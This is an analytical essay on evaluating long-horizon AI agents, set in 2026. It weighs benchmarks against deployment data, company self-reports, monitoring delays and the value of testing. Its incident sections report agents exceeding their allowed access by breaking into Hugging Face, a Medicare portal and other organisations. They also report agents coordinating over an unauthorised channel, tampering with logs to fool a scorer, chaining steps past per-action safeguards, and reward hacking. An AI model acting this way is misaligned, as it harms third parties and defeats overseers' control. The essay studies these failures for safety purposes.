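In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks favor tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and so leave out the mess of real work. Now that companies publish records of how agents do on their own staff's tasks, he writes, "it's time to shift from being AI theorists to being AI empiricists". Short tests would still be useful for ranking a new model against older ones before release. Evaluators could then learn from actual use how it does on work that lasts days or weeks.

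Some features of that work are hard to put into a test. Epoch AI contrasts adapting a small language model, which a benchmark can cover, with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

Deployment also produces more agent work than an evaluator could pay for. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). In the worked example, six runs of each of the thirty 160-hour tasks would take about 900 agent workdays if agents are four times as fast as people. At the October rate, the agents of about 160 OpenAI researchers do that much work in a day, and the company pays for it because it wants the work done.

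Deployment feedback also remains useful after agents have outgrown a test suite. When agents become good at one kind of work, people give them harder work, and the new failures show the current limits of what agents can do. However, a failure in real use can do harm that a failed test cannot.

Some effects appear only in a workplace. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had declined during 2026 and that one team had stopped the sessions. The company also found fewer posts in one of its main channels for technical help and knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions.

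### OpenAI's record of its own research

In November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI had explained its method in September. An AI agent classified whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose true result it could determine, and left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

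In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a person had helped the agent. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology, so the two reports do not form one series.

METR's formula can turn the November success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below assigns each group of tasks a single length, the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 hours and 5.7 hours).

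| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending a curve fitted to two points to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

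Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reported success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Across broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. METR's suite of software tasks could not have revealed this pattern and might have suggested the opposite.

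OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the main ideas in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex. One said his own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reports. Such accounts depend on memory and on how people divide credit, but a test cannot show whether an agent would have thought of a research question that the evaluator supplied.

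### How far benchmarks are from the office

For each company, Naam compares two estimates of the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The first is implied by its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as a doubling. The second, from the company's own records, is 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google, by his reckoning. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's, but for a single period, with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The index-based estimate is 33 times as long as the one from company records for OpenAI, and 41 times as long for Google.

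Multiplying back gives benchmark horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. If the extrapolation starts from Claude Mythos Preview's four hours, it covers only 1.1 doublings for OpenAI and 0.6 for Google, so the rule of thumb can introduce only a small error. OpenAI's ratio would be 40 if a doubling took four index points and 26 if it took seven.

The 16-minute estimate is less certain. Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. Because the October curve is so flat, a small error in the success rate also changes the horizon a lot. If agents succeeded on 85% of 16-minute tasks instead of 80%, their 80% horizon would be 27 minutes and the ratio would be about 20.

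The two numbers may also be based on different measures of human time. METR uses the times of people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code, whereas OpenAI refers only to the time a human would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the difference in familiarity alone would shrink the 33-fold ratio to between 2 and 7. Naam allows for a tenfold difference from familiarity but argues that this is too small to explain the ratios.

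The gap is smaller at the 50% level. Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is 14 to 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data, a ratio within the range METR found between newcomers and maintainers. Much of the disagreement at this level could therefore be about whether to count newcomers' or maintainers' hours.

A constant gap would matter less than a growing one. If agents in offices improved as fast as they do on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. The table above supports this for the 80% horizon. At 50%, with a doubling time of five months, the gap would roughly double each year, widening much more slowly than the 80% figures suggest.

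Which success rate matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. A manager who wants to hand over work without checking it needs agents to succeed at least 80% of the time, and by that standard OpenAI's agents have barely progressed. But a researcher who can spot a failure and start another run benefits greatly from an agent that succeeds half the time.

### The tasks people choose to hand over

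OpenAI warned in November that part of the rise in success could come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, Infobae reports. This effect could be large because success rates differ widely between kinds of work. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of task, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing serving code (25%). If the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the model. OpenAI reported in September that monitoring was among the uses of agents that had grown most notably since January.

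Researchers had also begun to delegate longer and harder work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the real improvement. The published figures do not show which effect is larger. OpenAI could reduce the problem by reporting success for a fixed mix of tasks, much as statisticians track prices with a fixed basket of goods.

The classifier also creates a selection problem, because OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and open-ended work is the most likely to end that way. OpenAI's data therefore lean toward tasks with a clear result, the same fault Naam finds in benchmarks. Some of the recorded successes may also be overstated, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar.

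People also rarely give an agent tasks they expect it to fail, so usage records contain few attempts at the edge of its ability. An evaluator can assign a month-long task and learn something even if every run fails, but a researcher who expects the agent to fail will do the task herself and leave no record. Usage records also contain little evidence about dangerous abilities, because few employees ask an agent to break into a company's network during normal work.

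### How long the work would have taken without AI

A company cannot tell from an AI agent's success rate how much faster its research is going. It has to know how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the cleanest way to find out is an experiment that randomizes when people may use it.

METR ran such a trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterward believed it had cut their time by 20%. The slowdown, measured with tools from early 2025, no longer describes current agents, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust later surveys.

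Some developers declined to take part in METR's follow-up study, or kept certain tasks out of it, because they expected AI to speed up the work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand. By early 2026, METR therefore considered the study's method unreliable, though it thought that newer models did speed developers up.

The missing tasks bias the result downward. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would triple the speed of five and not change the rest. AI would save a third of the time across all ten. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, AI would save only 11% of the time on the remaining six.

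Many developers also ran several agents at once. Suppose someone supervises four agents on four tasks and finishes all four in two hours. A study that times each task separately records two hours for each, so it shows no gain if each would have taken two hours by hand. METR is looking for alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

Counting output avoids the need for volunteers, but it requires assumptions about what the output is worth. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's first time-horizon paper, used economic models to estimate what this implies for a researcher's total output. All of the models gave more than a twofold increase from coding agents alone, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Other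 METR staff disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Agents may well write longer code than people do, which would make the true gain smaller.

### Inspection from inside

METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 combined many such measures. Its staff had from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the METR report that thezvi quotes at length, they had access to:

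- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and what agents had spent on them
- records of training compute and of improvements in training methods
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- code output, spending on agents and staff surveys
- about 15 interviews with key employees

METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most precise figure behind the estimate was for growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

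The clearest gain from inside access was the data on unreleased models. Thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the internal models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had earlier estimated a speedup of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

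METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than twice that pace. Naam cites a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Training compute is only one input, so both findings could be partly right. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's speedup came from catching up with its competitors, which is easier than moving ahead of them.

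The assessment went much further than METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which addressed the same question with five tasks. After the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, thezvi notes, so the internal evidence changed the minds of people who already knew the public test results.

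But METR's inspection still relied on tests. The index behind the 1.9 combines benchmark scores, and like other benchmarks it covers tasks that are easy to check. If AI speeds up only that kind of work, 1.9 overstates Anthropic's overall progress. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. METR also saw reasons the figure could be too low, since agents are taking over more research tasks and could accelerate progress further.

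NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of the team disagreed about how to read the evidence. Readers cannot resolve the disagreement themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

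In its June progress report, METR (2026) nevertheless called the periodic company-wide assessments it had been planning "much more promising" than judging single models at release. The comparison concerned risks from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An inspection can look for misalignment in everything a company's agents do, including agents running on models it never releases.

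### Companies as judges of their own agents

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and announced the result itself. The definition is also easy to meet, because "under human direction" doesn't limit how much help the system can get. Two months later, OpenAI's agents still completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone.

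Staff surveys are the weakest of the evidence companies publish. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how employees used the company's model provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and their framing was poor. METR also cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

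In the autumn assessment, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the Slack polls in this evidence very weak. Employees answered them with little effort, and an individual who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. At OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. This shows that people value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much work the agents complete.

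Outsiders can also bring real work into a test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which a team based at Princeton gave leading agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of credit and computing. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

The team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and found that the agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A short test is unlikely to reveal these failures because they concern judgment over several days.

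The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two cases are also too few to estimate a success rate. But the agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same problem, so nobody had to pay for a human baseline.

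## Does deployment feedback arrive before the harm does?

A failure in real use may harm someone before the developer hears of it. Feedback can replace a long test only if somebody notices the problem and tells a person who can stop the agent, and that person acts while the damage is still small and reversible.

### How much harm a delay allows

If N agents each commit harmful acts at a rate of r per day, and the developer needs D days to notice and stop them, the expected number of harmful acts is

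harmful acts = N × r × D

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents and one harmful act occurs per 100,000 agent-days (an agent-day is one agent working for one day). That is 0.3 acts a day, so about 3 would occur if the company took nine days to respond, and about 25 if it took 84. Both delays occurred at OpenAI in 2026. The company took nine days to trace an attack that its agents began on July 11, and about 84 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

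Testing would be unlikely to reveal a failure this rare. An evaluator would need about 300,000 agent-days of runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The worked example's suite of 160-hour tasks takes about 900 agent-days, which gives a chance of less than 1%. The 30,000 deployed agents reach 300,000 agent-days in ten days. Rare failures therefore tend to appear first in deployment, and a company that wants to limit the harm has to run fewer agents or respond faster.

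The formula assumes a constant rate, but a failure that nobody notices during training can become more frequent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes earned rewards in training for exploiting their surroundings, and did so more often as one training run went on. If the rate in the example doubled every four weeks, an 84-day delay would allow about 85 acts instead of 25. A nine-day delay would still allow only about 3.

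Agents may also influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used a shared channel that the company had not authorized, so each could use what the others discovered. An average of 0.3 harmful acts a day could then mean many months without any, followed by hundreds at once. The company could learn little from a few quiet weeks, and it might respond only after the whole burst. The agents' main attack, on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, lasted three days, and OpenAI traced it a week after it ended.

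### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

Four incidents, all from training or testing rather than customers' use, show how long such delays can be:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | By July 21 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
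| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Google model breaks into three companies | May | End of July | Date not given | September |

The discovery of the Hugging Face attack led to the discovery of the other incidents. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found all three break-ins within a day, although the transcripts of the earliest dated from April. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular, the Israeli firm that ran the tests for both Anthropic and Google, told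 Google about the Gemini hacks at the end of July. OpenAI found the Australian break-in in August, while reviewing its past runs. Without the Hugging Face discovery, the other incidents might have stayed hidden much longer, and there may be more that nobody has found.

Those affected did not reliably raise the alarm either. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the Medicare breach. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on it four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*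 (2026), OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been canceled.

OpenAI received its first feedback weeks before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team saw agents using the unauthorized channel and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team closed the routes it knew about and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling the response did not understand what the agents' communication meant. The attack began six days after the security team opened its incident. Faster detection would have made little difference unless somebody with the authority to stop the runs had connected these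 signals.

Outside investigators could not fully examine that failure. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, which excluded the warnings of May and June. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need, including complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved. METR suggests starting with narrower investigations, so that the public and other developers get the basic facts sooner.

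In the Medicare case, about 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and another 29 passed before it told anyone in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. Government staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the company later said it had. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

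The harm was limited in these cases. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patients' records. But much of the damage could not be undone, because a developer can't recall a copied file. Even a quick response may be too slow. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model put a harmful file on a public website. The site's security system removed the file after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems.

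### Can monitoring shorten the delay?

Developers can use software to monitor agents as they work. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another model reads the reasoning an agent writes before it acts. It had monitors on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors with knowledge of this incident.

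OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the example of 30,000 agents, an average of 0.006 further harmful acts would occur in half an hour, compared with 25 over 84 days. But if the monitor misses one act in ten, and the company finds those only after 84 days, about 2.5 acts still go unchecked. Halving the misses would halve that number, while cutting the response time from 30 minutes to 30 seconds would hardly change it.

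The same staff also have to review false alarms. If the monitor raised one false alarm per 1,000 agent-days, the company would get 30 a day, more than a hundred for every real one. At up to half an hour each, they would take up to 15 hours of staff time a day, and people who see a hundred false alarms in a row may dismiss the next alarm even if it is real. OpenAI made the first version of a similar monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt agents less often.

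A monitor also needs records that agents can't alter. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs to fool the test's scorer. According to Axios, they also broke into some of OpenAI's systems and could read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. Agents that are better at hiding their work would leave less evidence for a monitor and for the staff who review transcripts afterward.

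### The risks of open-ended tests

To measure what a model can do, evaluators often switch off the safeguards that protect customers. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the evaluation behind the attack, and found that ChatGPT's software and standard instructions cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A test without safeguards gives the best evidence of a model's ability, but it is safe only if the agent cannot escape the test environment.

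The tasks an agent mostly fails, which reveal its limit, may also be the riskiest. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in that evaluation. Of the tasks that agents discussed over the unauthorized channel, 93% came from those 198. The agents that spent the most reasoning effort drove most of the activity. An agent with an impossible task, a large budget and no reward for stopping has plenty of time to try things the evaluator never intended.

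OpenAI is now training models to recognize a broken or impossible task and then ask for clarification or stop safely. This would usually make time-horizon estimates only slightly less precise, since METR counts a run as a failure whether the agent stops or keeps trying. But an agent that stopped too early on tasks it could have solved would look weaker than it is.

Anthropic's incidents came from a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access, so the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. In 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into a real organization's systems. At that rate, an evaluator making 1,000 runs per model, as METR does, would have about a 4% chance of at least one such run. Most of METR's tasks do not ask an agent to attack anything, which should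 lower the risk, but longer runs give an agent more opportunities to break into real systems.

Some of the remedies are simple. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Relying on the models to stop themselves is harder. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but then convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped once it saw that its target was real, and Google said that its Gemini model did the same in all three of its cases. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

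Making long tasks realistic makes them harder to contain, because a test of a month's ordinary office work would be unrealistic without internet access. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh realism against risk in such tests.

Containment also takes more resources as models become more capable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent more incidents. OpenAI has isolated its test environments further, used more computing power for monitors, moved staff to safety work and delayed its largest planned training run. It said these measures came at "significant cost" but gave no figure. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts.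 An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also temporarily halted training.

Outside evaluators need the same protection but usually have less money for it. A fault at one of them can affect several developers at once. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) links Irregular's tests to incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google. Irregular says it told all the affected companies in late July. Google saw no need to tell the public because its model had done no damage. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) notes that Google was among the last leading developers without a disclosed lapse.

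### The deployment that OpenAI paused

On July 20, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a deployment where feedback arrived early. The deployment involved an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry that spring. When OpenAI gave the model to staff for limited, monitored use, it behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

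Earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case it had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it got past its restrictions and published them on a public site. In another, it got around a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's safeguards had checked actions one at a time, so they did not detect the combined effect of the steps.

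OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It found that the model was worse at remembering its instructions during long runs and trained it to do better. It also added a monitor that follows a whole run, can pause it and alerts the user. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. It then restored access for a limited group, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

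OpenAI took this as evidence that staged deployment works. Few people had access, someone was watching, and the company could switch the model off. The failures also gave the company test cases that would have been hard to invent, since earlier models had stopped at the point where this one continued. Models that did better on those tests later behaved more safely in use. A fixed test suite of any length would have caught the problem only if it had happened to include the right situation.

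The same account is also evidence that the earlier tests missed an important problem. The unauthorized publication happened during an internal evaluation, the NanoGPT speedrun, and the model needed only an hour to find a way out. A test that gave the model a few hours, a restriction and a reason to break it could have revealed the problem before staff started using the model, without month-long tasks.

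OpenAI also could not fully reverse the damage. It quickly withdrew the published result, but other contestants had already seen the method, and at least six later records built on it. Claude Opus 4.7 used the method while another group was evaluating the model on the same contest, so the containment failure in OpenAI's test contaminated that group's test too.

OpenAI's evidence for the new safeguards is also limited. The replays covered situations where OpenAI already knew what to look for, and OpenAI rated the severity of the misses itself and published no counts. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out.

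Staged deployment protects only the activity it covers. While OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of one long-running model, agents driven mainly by an internal research model were attacking Hugging Face from evaluations that had no such monitor. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two models were the same. The paused deployment is good evidence that limited, monitored use can find failures and contain most of their effects, but weaker evidence that it can replace longer tests, since a fairly short test might have found the most visible failure first.

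### Which failures can wait for feedback

Staged deployment reduces the harm but delays feedback. If the company in the example started with 300 agents instead of 30,000, the expected number of harmful acts in 84 days would fall from 25 to 0.25. But the first harmful act would take 11 months on average, and a 30-day trial with 300 agents would have a 91% chance of ending without one.

A clean trial is therefore weak evidence. After 9,000 agent-days without a harmful act, the company could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 3,000. At full scale, that rate could still mean up to 10 harmful acts a day. Repeating the trial with 3,000 agents, again without a harmful act, would lower the limit to one a day. Each stage also has to include the kind of work the company plans to allow later, because a month of short tasks reveals little about how an agent behaves on long ones.

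Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a single act can do. If an agent writes faulty code or abandons a project halfway, the company loses some work and gains a new test case. For these failures, short tests followed by gradual, monitored release are probably a better use of money than a suite of month-long tasks. But if the first harmful act could be a catastrophe, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network or the escape of a model that can copy itself, even fast feedback would come too late. The developer then needs evidence before release that the model can't cause such harm or that its safeguards would hold. That evidence has to come from tests, even imprecise ones, or from not giving the agent the access it would need.

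Relying on feedback also means assuming that small failures will come before large ones. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents had caused an outage and set off an alert before the attack, and had left a long written record of what they were doing. OpenAI still did not stop them in time, and more capable agents may give fewer signs.

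## How much long-horizon evaluation is worth paying for?

A test helps with a release decision only if some result would lead the developer to act differently, by adding safeguards, restricting access or holding the agent back. A developer should pay no more for a test than its value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice without the test minus the expected loss from choosing after seeing the result.

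### What a result can change

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a new agent and thinks there is a 5% chance it could carry out a month-long cyberattack alone. If it can, releasing it with ordinary safeguards would cause an expected $200 million in damage. Strong safeguards would prevent the damage but cost $20 million in work and lost sales, whether or not the agent is dangerous.

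Without a test, the expected loss from releasing the agent is $10 million (5% of $200 million). That is less than the safeguards cost, so the developer releases it. Safeguards are the better choice only when the chance of danger is above 10%.

A perfect test would let the developer pay for safeguards only in the 5% of cases that need them, for an expected $1 million. Perfect information is therefore worth $9 million, the most that any test of this agent can be worth. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the value of perfect information as a ceiling on what to pay for a test. He also tends to reject tests that cost more than half that value, a rule of thumb he admits he can't document.

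Suppose a suite of month-long tasks flags 80% of dangerous agents and, through faulty tasks and luck, 10% of harmless ones. A flag raises the chance of danger from 5% to 30%, so the developer adds safeguards. A clean result lowers it to 1.2%, so the developer releases the agent. With the test, the expected loss is $4.7 million, including $2.7 million for safeguards and $2 million in damage from dangerous agents the test missed. That is $5.3 million less than without the test, so the test is worth $5.3 million. The 160-hour suite in the earlier cost example would cost about $2.3 million in baselines and computing for one model, so it would pay for itself with this one decision if the tasks were cheap to write.

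A saturated suite of short tasks could be worth nothing to a developer deciding whether to release an agent. Suppose the suite flags 90% of dangerous agents but also 60% of harmless ones, because both kinds solve nearly all of its tasks. A flag then raises the chance that the agent is dangerous to only 7%, so the developer releases it whatever the result.

The value of the long test also depends on what the developer believed beforehand:

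| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without the test | Value of the long test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Release | $0 |
| 5% | Release | $5.3 million |
| 10% | Either | $12.6 million |
| 20% | Add safeguards | $7.2 million |
| 50% | Add safeguards | $0 |

The test can change the decision about safeguards only if the chance of danger beforehand is between about 1.4% and 33%. If that chance is 0.5%, a result that flags danger raises it to only about 4%, which is too low to justify safeguards. If it is 50%, a clean result lowers it to 18%, which is too high to go without them.

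Higher stakes do not always make a test more valuable. If the damage would be $20 billion, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%. A clean result on the long test leaves that chance at 1.2%, so the developer should add safeguards whatever the result, and the test is worth nothing. The test would have to flag more than 98% of dangerous agents for a clean result to justify an ordinary release. Tests become more valuable when caution is expensive. If no safeguards worked and the developer's only precaution was to withhold the agent, at a cost of $2 billion, a perfect test would be worth $900 million.

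If testing delays the release by 30 days at $200,000 a day, the delay costs $6 million, more than the long test is worth at a 5% chance of danger. The test's value also depends on whose losses are counted. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the $200 million loss would release the agent even if the test flagged it, so the test would be worth nothing to the developer but $5.3 million to society.

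### Building far longer suites now

METR's January 2026 suite contains 82 tasks of under four minutes, more than a third of the total. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of them, so they are little help in measuring its limit. In April 2026, critics of METR's chart therefore called for many more tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. They said METR could afford to build these tasks and asked why it hadn't. The worked example supports their case, because a suite that can no longer distinguish strong agents from dangerous ones doesn't help with a release decision.

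Falling prices are another reason to pay for long tests early. Ben Cottier (2025) reports in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a task that an agent can do for $900 today would cost between $1 and $100 in a year. Thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, but it shows what many people will soon be able to do cheaply, while there is still time to prepare.

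METR staff agreed that the suite had too few long tasks and said they were working on it, but they denied that money was the main obstacle. Human baselines for two of METR's task collections had already taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete. MirrorCode, a suite of long programming tasks that METR built with Epoch AI, was less representative than METR's existing tasks, and agents had partly saturated it before it was finished. METR staff also expect long tasks to get exponentially harder to build and less valid, since most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not self-contained. They argue that maintaining the time horizon in its original form will at some point no longer be worth the effort.

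The timing also counts against the proposal. If five days means 40 working hours, the suite could have measured horizons up to 3.3 times Opus 4.6's 12 hours. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would have reached that limit in about six months, or around October, even if METR had finished the suite on the day the critics asked for it.

METR staff think they may be able to tell next year whether AI speeds up research tenfold, but not whether an agent's horizon is longer than 200 hours. They consider speedup more important for AI's wider effects, and a safety rule about automated AI research depends on it directly. For a rule about month-long attacks, speedup is a poor substitute for measuring the agent's horizon. A few long cyber scenarios would probably be worth more there than a general suite of software tasks.

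### Spending on reliability instead

In May 2026, METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had exhausted the suite only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. He sees plenty of room left at 80% and more at 95%, and considers reliability the main weakness of generative AI. On this view, evaluators should run the tasks they already have more often and more carefully before paying for longer ones.

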